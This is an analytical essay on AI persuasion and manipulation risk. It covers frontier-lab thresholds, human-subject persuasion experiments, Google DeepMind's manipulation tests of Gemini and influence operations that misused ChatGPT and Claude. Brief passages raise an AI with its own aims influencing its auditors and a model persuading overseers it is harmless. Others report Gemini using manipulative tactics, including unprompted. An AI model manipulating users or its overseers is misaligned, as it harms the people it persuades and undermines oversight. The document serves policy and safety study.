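Deciding what to count as persuasion is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a model's effect on attitudes and its effect on petition signing across 15 combinations of model and prompt (r = 0.05). Of the eight prompts, the one to provide information was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while behavior changed mostly among people who did. Severe harm would come from what people do, so basing a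 threshold on attitude ratings alone could put models in the wrong order.

Experiments with people are too slow to repeat for every small update, and OpenAI wants automated tests for each release its framework covers. Some researchers use a model as the audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) always uses o4-mini as the "voter", and nearly all the models tested changed the voter's opinion more than half the time. Such a test is easy to run, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's games against GPT-4o. A developer could use it as a first screen and reserve studies of people for models that score highly. OpenAI's framework already allows for this in its deep dives, and Google DeepMind has run a manipulation study with human participants.

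Developers can therefore measure persuasive ability well enough to compare models and notice a jump. OpenAI also asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and no one has established that a 10-point shift in a survey does. But OpenAI's automated biology tests are proxies too, so the lack of an established link is a weak reason to treat persuasion differently from biology.

### What is new since 2021

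Persuasion has long been a business, and campaigns spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, but skilled persuaders were scarce. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second and could hold any number of conversations at once.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. These figures include the cost of getting voters to pay attention and date from when models were only as persuasive as advertisements. If attention costs the same today, more persuasive models should have lowered the chatbot figure further. They also found traditional methods much easier to scale, because few voters will seek out a political chatbot. Even so, a small group can now afford a kind of persuasion that used to require a large staff, which makes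 this capability net new in OpenAI's sense.

### Which harms count as severe

OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion is a plausible risk if there is an identifiable causal path from it to harm of that severity. Chen and colleagues describe a hostile foreign actor who uses models to flood a country with personalized political content until it causes civil unrest. A campaign could turn people against vaccination during an epidemic, or fraudsters could run convincing conversations with millions of targets. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI system with aims of its own could influence the people who audit it. None of this has happened on such a scale, but persuasion still meets the criterion, which requires only an identifiable path.

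Severity is less clear. The harm that people most often fear from persuasion is a manipulated election. OpenAI's definition would count one only if it led to war, mass violence or an economic disaster, because a stolen election kills nobody directly and nobody knows its cost in dollars. OpenAI says that it deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. Severity was probably its main reason for removing persuasion, since the one sentence that explains the removal refers to this definition.

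OpenAI accepts an indirect route to severe harm when it tracks AI self-improvement. It does so because faster research might have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", without saying who would die or what would be destroyed. By that standard, a model that could swing national elections would surely qualify. OpenAI could answer that self-improvement is special because it might happen too fast for the company to notice other dangers. That is a good reason to track self-improvement, but it doesn't show that the consequences of persuasion are mild. Whether persuasion meets the criterion depends on how many steps OpenAI allows between a capability and the resulting deaths or destruction, and the framework sets no limit.

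### How long persuasion lasts

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The last criterion requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. If persuasion wears off by itself, the harm might look easy to remedy, and several teams have followed up with their participants to see whether the effect lasts.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
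|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, UK policy issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, US immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, UK policy issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was small but still detectable, while the effect of human persuaders was not. All four results come from one or two short sessions, and no one has tested whether regular conversations with the same chatbot would sustain or increase an effect.

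Persuasion can have lasting results even after people's attitudes revert, because they may already have acted. Four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus. By then, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, persuasion shortly before a deadline such as an election can have permanent results, because voters who later change their minds again cannot withdraw their votes.

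### Could society absorb it?

OpenAI says many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society can deal with much of the risk from moderately persuasive models. But the old Critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, and he argues that society could not cope with such a model, even with advance warning. He also doubts that OpenAI should leave the High level to society.

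Mowshowitz thinks the last criterion is the only technical ground for the exclusion, and considers it a mistake. He writes that a harm may be reversible in theory and still continue "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to" stop it. For instance, a sufficiently persuasive model could convince the people in charge that it was not very persuasive. He thinks OpenAI is treating the risk as ordinary and reversible because it looks that way today.

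Election research suggests that people are much harder to persuade than this. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that commentators greatly overestimated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections. They cite a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers gave the same average. In another study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or views of the candidates. Most voters have long-standing loyalties, adjust their beliefs only slightly when they learn something new, and pay little attention to political messages.

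The laboratory results are compatible with this. Suppose that a month before polling day, a campaign gets one voter in twenty to have a conversation like those in Lin's US experiment. If the conversation moves each of them by 3 points on a 100-point scale and a third of that effect lasts, the electorate's average moves by 0.05 points. Few elections are close enough for that to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly qualify their own findings, because their participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce outside a survey.

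The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, also saw no significant evidence that AI had altered 2024 election results in countries including the UK and France, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the Future of Free Speech. The best-known incidents, such as the calls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote, differed in kind from the experiments. There is little evidence about ordinary use of AI in campaigns. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections, we’re still working in the dark* describes an effort to archive AI-made campaign material with a trade body for political consultants, undertaken because public debate had focused on the most harmful deepfakes.

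This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chatbots are already deciding elections, but a weaker one to Mowshowitz, who is concerned with later models. The field experiments tested advertisements and human campaigners, both of which current models beat in the laboratory, and the 2024 elections took place before the models in the 2026 experiments existed. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with one of those models, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader. Most of these views were not deeply held, and the effect faded, so the models remain far from the old Critical level. But they went from matching advertisements to beating them within a few months, and a threshold is supposed to warn of that kind of change.

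The difficulty of reaching voters may not last either. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Whoever controls a popular chatbot would not need to pay to reach voters. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors could gain control of such a system. The estimate of one voter in twenty would not apply in that case.

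Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect them from being persuaded. It did not change the persuasive effect in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues. In Salvi's debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward its side, though this may be because good arguments made them suspect an AI. Suspicion of a chatbot's motives works better, at least according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics.

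On present evidence, most harm from persuasion is too slow and reversible to meet the last criterion, except harm that becomes final on a fixed date, such as an election result. A model at the old Critical level would probably meet that criterion. OpenAI can cite this criterion and severity to defend leaving persuasion out of its Tracked Categories. Leaving it out of the Research Categories is harder to defend, because a capability does not have to meet the five criteria to be included there.

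## What does a threshold for manipulation look like in use?

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it has since tested several Gemini models against this one. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation under its framework, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

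### What the level covers and requires

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold for manipulation if it is so manipulative that its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect this to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

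The threat is that someone misuses a highly manipulative model and causes large-scale harm. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind distinguishes process harm, in which a model gets around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, such as lost money, injury, psychological damage or a weakened democracy. The level covers only outcome harm, and seems to cover only models that talk directly to the people they influence. It would probably not cover a group that used Gemini to write posts for a network of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators do look for that kind of campaign, so the two companies are guarding against partly different dangers.

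Two kinds of safeguard apply once a model reaches the level. The first is security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because someone who stole them could remove the model's refusals. Version 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 on a scale from RAND, a research organization. The second is protections for the released product, which might include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Staff must test these protections and write a safety case, an argument that the protections reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Google can release the model to the public only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case.

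Google DeepMind doesn't recommend stricter security, reasoning that harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI could defend excluding persuasion in much the same way, but Google DeepMind kept the threshold and used this reasoning to choose a less demanding safeguard.

Google DeepMind calls the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the level may change substantially. The level is still formally binding, and Version 3.0 put manipulation under the same criteria for accepting risk as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Version 3.0 also had exploratory levels for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), but those had no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

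### What version 3.1 changed

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April. It is the only version published without a press release, according to an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new version kept the definition of the manipulation level but raised the recommended security to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures might include background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

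Google DeepMind also changed the alert threshold for manipulation. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Version 3.0 defined the one for manipulation in terms of Google DeepMind's tests, but in version 3.1 it may also draw on expert assessments and other information. If a model crosses the threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the level still distant, its response may include moving the threshold. This may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it makes the warning less firm.

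Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind created these levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. A new description of the company's internal governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body that decides on a release.

### The March 2026 study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains Google DeepMind's test method and applies it to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

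They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups:

- **No AI.** Participants turned over cards with arguments that favored one side.
- **AI with a hidden goal.** Participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model which side to promote, but also told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They did not ask it to use manipulative tactics.
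- **AI told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on it, first without paying and then with their own money. In the policy experiments, on topics such as facial recognition by police, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real $1 bonus on their choice. In health, they compared two dietary supplements, and could ask for advice or give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

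Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy, or how far people's beliefs and behavior change, separately from propensity, or how often the model tries to manipulate them. To measure propensity, they had another model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and false promises.

They reported efficacy as odds ratios. One outcome was whether a belief strengthened, meaning it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale it already leaned toward. In finance, this happened to 99 of 588 eligible people who saw cards (17%) and 316 of 644 who talked with the AI told to manipulate (49%). The odds were 99 to 489 in the first group and 316 to 328 in the second, so the odds ratio was 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards.

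In this table, the first number in each cell is for the AI with only a hidden goal and the second is for the AI told to manipulate.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04 |
| Belief switched to the other side | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79 / 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
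| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02 / 1.16 |

The AI changed beliefs more than behavior, and the topic made a large difference. The only clear effects on behavior were on petition signing in the policy experiments and staking money in the finance ones. In health, the AI with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which may explain this result as much as any weakness in Gemini. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

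When told to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But in nine of the twelve comparisons between the two AI groups, the instruction made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. Some tactics may have backfired, since people changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They did so more often in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number they tested.

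A developer therefore can't replace experiments on people with an automated count of manipulative phrases. A developer could also train a model to follow a behavior specification that rules out appeals to guilt and fear without making the model much less able to change minds.

Outcomes also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one place may not hold in another. But they pooled the groups for this comparison, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of what they had just read.

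The study could not test for severe harm, because researchers cannot ethically cause it. Google DeepMind cautioned in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior elsewhere. The company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is looking for an ethical way to test deeply held personal beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues also left out the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns.

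### How Gemini models have scored

Google DeepMind first reported a result for the level in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. It recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that had been told to persuade them and offered a list of manipulative tactics, and the other 189 saw cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not detectably more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind wrote that the results did not come near the alert threshold, but did not say where the threshold was. It concluded that the model had not reached the level and approved the release.

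The same tests showed that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when the researchers asked it only to help a simulated user decide. This did not count against the release because Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the level. The company said it would keep monitoring the behavior and explore more safeguards. The level also does not measure whether a model will refuse to promote extreme views. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reported that Gemini had become worse at refusing while GPT and Claude had improved.

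Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives 3.6 as the model's highest odds ratio for a change in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind again found that the model was below the alert threshold and had not reached the level, but again did not publish the threshold. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues reported the ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. Readers cannot tell whether that ratio would have crossed the alert threshold, or whether Google DeepMind would have counted a finance result.

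Testing had grown by October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes threat models and independent external testing. Its assessment of manipulation against the level runs about eleven pages, longer than its assessment of weapons or cyberattacks. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

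The manipulation threshold has so far led to regular tests and published verdicts, but no manipulation result is known to have delayed or restricted a Gemini release. Cyber capability has had more visible effects. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the capability level itself. The company released the model with cyber safeguards as a precaution. Google later launched Gemini 4 Carbon with targeted access for people who defend computer systems, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). General release followed on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

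### Scores, forbidden acts and incidents

A developer can act when a model reaches a set score on a capability test, when a user violates the usage policy, or when an incident shows that a model has contributed to harm.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | Would two people agree that it had occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The developer before release, and later anyone who can pay for the experiment | Usually on the score, but not necessarily on whether the model has reached the level |
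| Forbidden act by a user | The user and the developer, and sometimes the people targeted | Usually in plain cases, but often not on whether a message is manipulative |
| Incident | Potentially anyone, including victims and journalists | Often on the event, but seldom on how much harm the AI caused |

Google DeepMind has made the score easier to check by publishing the materials for its experiments, but deciding whether a score reaches the level is difficult. In the March study, Gemini 3 Pro raised the share of people who strengthened their investment preference from 17% to 49%. Many readers would call that a substantial change, yet Google DeepMind had decided that the model was well short of the level. It could reasonably answer that moving imaginary money is far from severe harm, but then the decision depends on an estimate of how many people would be exposed to such a model, what they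 would do and how much harm would result. The framework has no formula for that estimate and, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

"High stakes" also leaves room for judgment. Google DeepMind decides which contexts to identify as high stakes, and has so far published results for policy, finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues mention mental health, companionship and romance as other contexts that may matter. A model that is harmless as a financial adviser could still be dangerous as a companion. The framework acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

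Google DeepMind could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing the alert threshold as an odds ratio, along with the topics and the comparison materials. The materials are needed because the same model would look more manipulative when compared with weaker cards, as the health results suggest. Outsiders could then check whether a model had reached the alert threshold, although a fixed number would not settle what counts as severe harm.

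A ban on manipulation has a similar problem. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts and laypeople to label model replies that were hard to classify. Experts' agreement with an automated judge was only slightly better than chance (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their agreement with laypeople was no better than chance (−0.046). On clear examples, the judge matched expert labels about 95% of the time. A ban on writing campaign leaflets is easier to apply, because an investigator can often recognize a leaflet without deciding whether it is manipulative. A developer can also close an account without first estimating severe harm.

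Under Google DeepMind's framework, information about incidents can lead the company to revise a safety case or its safeguards after release, but the framework does not name an incident that would oblige it to withdraw a model. Such an incident would be hard to define for manipulation. The calls in a fake Joe Biden voice were easy to recognize as an incident, but it is much harder to say how many people didn't vote because of them. People whom a chatbot has manipulated may not realize it, and a gradual change of opinion across millions of private conversations might go unnoticed.

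## What do usage policies forbid, and how well are influence operations caught?

Google DeepMind runs experiments to decide whether a Gemini model is too manipulative. OpenAI relies more on banning political uses and on investigators who look for violators. How well OpenAI's approach protects the public depends on what the ban covers and how many violators the investigators find.

### What the policies forbid

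OpenAI has the broadest ban of the three companies compared here. In October 2025 it merged the rules for its products into one list, which forbade "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The current edition still bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Read literally, it forbids a volunteer from using ChatGPT to write an honest leaflet for a city council candidate.

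Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. Users told it that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Its looser rule, which took effect on 15 September 2025, forbade only political uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". Under that wording, the volunteer may write the leaflet with Claude but may not tailor it to particular groups of voters.

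The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids trying to deceive people by impersonating someone or by making "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes". It has no general ban on campaigning.

All three companies forbid deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines influence operations by their use of deception, regardless of how persuasive or accurate the content is. An entirely accurate article under a false name still breaks the rule against deception.

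### Who falls outside the rules

A usage policy binds only customers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can run it privately, so the developer sees none of the prompts and has no account to close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan Chinese "cyber special operations", including one against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) notes that the strategy for cyber special operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that the operators run locally. OpenAI may therefore have seen only a small part of that program.

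Other influence operations target chatbots themselves. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported in October that researchers had exposed a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. The researchers believe the network was meant to get chatbots to favor certain candidates. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake think tank that a marketing firm set up on behalf of Israel's government and presented as American. In just over a week, the institute published more than 100 unsigned reports, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Operators like these don't need an account with the company whose model they want to influence, so the company can't stop them by banning accounts, though it can try to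 keep their pages out of its data.

Many people who use AI models to persuade others also break no rules. A lobbyist who argues openly and in her own name would probably comply with Anthropic's and Google's policies, however many people she persuades. Under OpenAI's policies, she would need one of the exceptions the company grants to approved partners.

Usage policies also don't bind the developer. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT talks about a ballot measure, it would not be breaking its usage policy. Any limit on the company has to come from elsewhere, such as its behavior specification or the law.

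### From a first signal to a ban

An investigation can start inside or outside an AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes how the company found several operations. Its own detection systems led it to a platform for manipulating politics in Malaysia, and an outside group tipped it off about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. It found a network of about 70 fake news sites while investigating other influence operations in the region. Other technology companies also send tips. A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

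Investigators then work out what the account holder was doing. They can compare what the model wrote with what has appeared online to see whether the operators published it and under whose name. They also look for links between things that seem separate. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites, which looked like independent local newsrooms, to one account. The sites ran on shared hosting infrastructure behind a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

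The next step is attribution, or working out who is responsible. The developer has evidence that a social network lacks, because it can read the operators' prompts. In one of the June cases, OpenAI noticed that users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), and used terms typical of China's public security system. One user called his accounts a "water army", a common Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably working in the Chinese Communist Party's interests but could not establish which institution they belonged to.

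The developer then closes the accounts and sometimes cuts off the organization behind them. Anthropic also builds automated detectors from an operation's patterns to recognize similar activity later. Both companies share information with authorities and other companies. This matters because an AI developer can't take down a post or a website. Fortune (2026) found the website of one Russian front still online after OpenAI banned the accounts that promoted it.

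AI companies and social networks see different stages of an influence operation. Anthropic said "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", according to WDBO. A social network usually notices later, when posts are circulating, but it can measure how many people they reach, which the AI company has to estimate from outside.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. The scale rates how far an operation's content has spread from where the operators posted it. "Breakout" means that real people outside the operation have picked up the content.

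| Category | How far the content has spread | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with breakout | The 70 fake news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Out of social media and into mainstream media | The articles of "Bogus Bylines" |
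| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases described here |

The scale is useful because investigators can often check a rating against public evidence, such as a newspaper article. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, which is what the persuasion experiments measured. An operation can reach Category 4 with articles that hardly anyone reads. A chatbot that manipulated a million people in private conversations might not register on the scale, because nothing would have spread from one place to another.

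### OpenAI's cases in 2026

OpenAI published detailed accounts of five operations between June and October.

| Operation | Known period of activity | Operators | Main use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Comments, images and work reports |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Users probably in China, institution unknown | Comments and cartoons |
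| Burke Institute | Website from February 2025, bans announced in August 2026 | Users very likely in Russia | Posts promoting the website |
| "Dark Clark" | At least March to May 2026 | Users in Russia, with possible links to an organization called Politology | Reports to superiors |
| "Bogus Bylines" | July 2025 to October 2026 | Users in Iran, possibly working for hire | Editing articles and writing to editors |

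The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They based a comic strip on a regional newspaper's real reporting about electricity prices and posted their material alongside links to genuine news. They wrote reports on how to keep their Facebook accounts from being detected. When they asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

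The users behind "Tech and Tariffs" wanted cartoons that criticized US trade policy and showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated this operation Category 1 and found no meaningful breakout for the data center campaign either. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dates both to late 2025 and early 2026, so the public learned of them several months later.

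OpenAI did not explain how it found either group. It also had a stake in both cases, since it depends on data centers, and accounts connected to the second group spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. A company that chooses which operations to investigate and report may pay more attention to those that target it, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

In the August case, AI-generated social media posts led investigators to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website listed figures such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet,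 some with the wrong author's name. At least three of the people listed were current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

The operators used ChatGPT only for promotion, not to write the website. Most of the posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Some real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

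On 8 October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes the two most successful of the five campaigns. One of them, "Dark Clark", is named after Mia Clark, an invented person through whom Russian operators appear to have run the Social Research Center, a research organization. The center hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center, many of them original research.

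The same operators made cruder fakes. By their own account, in May 2026 they emailed Peruvian schools from an address that seemed to belong to education officials in Lima and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them. During protests in Bolivia the same month, the group released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

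"Dark Clark" was the first operation OpenAI rated Category 5. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. The press stories and official denials are firmer evidence because they exist independently of the operators' reports.

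In the "Bogus Bylines" operation, Iranian users invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles at about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The articles often attracted few comments. The same users wrote batches of social media comments, which did even worse. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Neither Johnson nor Antoniuk explains what first drew OpenAI's attention to the two October operations.

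### Cases from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's case in the Central African Republic shows that one account can support several parts of an influence operation. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner mercenary group created and funded in 2017. He gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and told it to avoid formatting that would look machine-written. He also had it draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and criteria for scoring the staff's articles. When Claude flagged the political weight of those criteria as a problem, he gave them more neutral names and kept the scoring.

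Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have exposed them to action by the security forces. The user then attributed the material to anonymous sources. Anthropic rated the operation Category 4 because its content aired daily on FM radio and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, which succeeded Wagner's influence branch and is reportedly controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service.

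Google publishes less detail about individual operations. In January 2025 its threat intelligence group reported that Iranian users accounted for about three-quarters of Gemini use by the influence operators it had identified. The most active Chinese operator, a network called DRAGONBRIDGE, used Gemini mainly for research and for writing and translating content. In 2022 this network had used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a rare-earths company, over a planned processing plant in Texas. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google can also remove an operation's YouTube channels, because it owns YouTube.

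### What the low reach means

When OpenAI first reported on influence operations in 2024, none had gone above Category 2, according to The Decoder. Johnson writes that few have since. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement.

Policing may explain some of this. Anthropic believes it stopped several operations, including the 70 news sites, before they could build an audience. But the operators of those sites had registered their domains in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it removed from December 2025 onward. In the meantime, the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Hardly anyone seems to have responded, so the operation would probably have failed even without a ban.

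Nimmo gave Bond of NPR a simpler explanation in 2024, saying that operators can generate as much content as they like but will struggle without a believable way to get it to people. Later cases support this. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations, and those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. "Bogus Bylines" had real editors, and the Central African operation had a radio station. In Anthropic's cases, content also traveled furthest through state broadcasters.

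Darren Linvill, who studies media manipulation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But neither October operation needed a model more persuasive than a skilled person. OpenAI found that both closely resembled influence operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold therefore probably would not have held back the models these operators used, whereas a usage policy applies to a model regardless of its capability. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns change public opinion remains uncertain.

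The cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones for publication, so the typical operation it catches may have even less reach. More seriously, investigators can only describe operators who left enough traces to be found, and many of these were careless. In 2024 some operators accidentally posted system messages from OpenAI, which revealed that their content was machine-written. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose.

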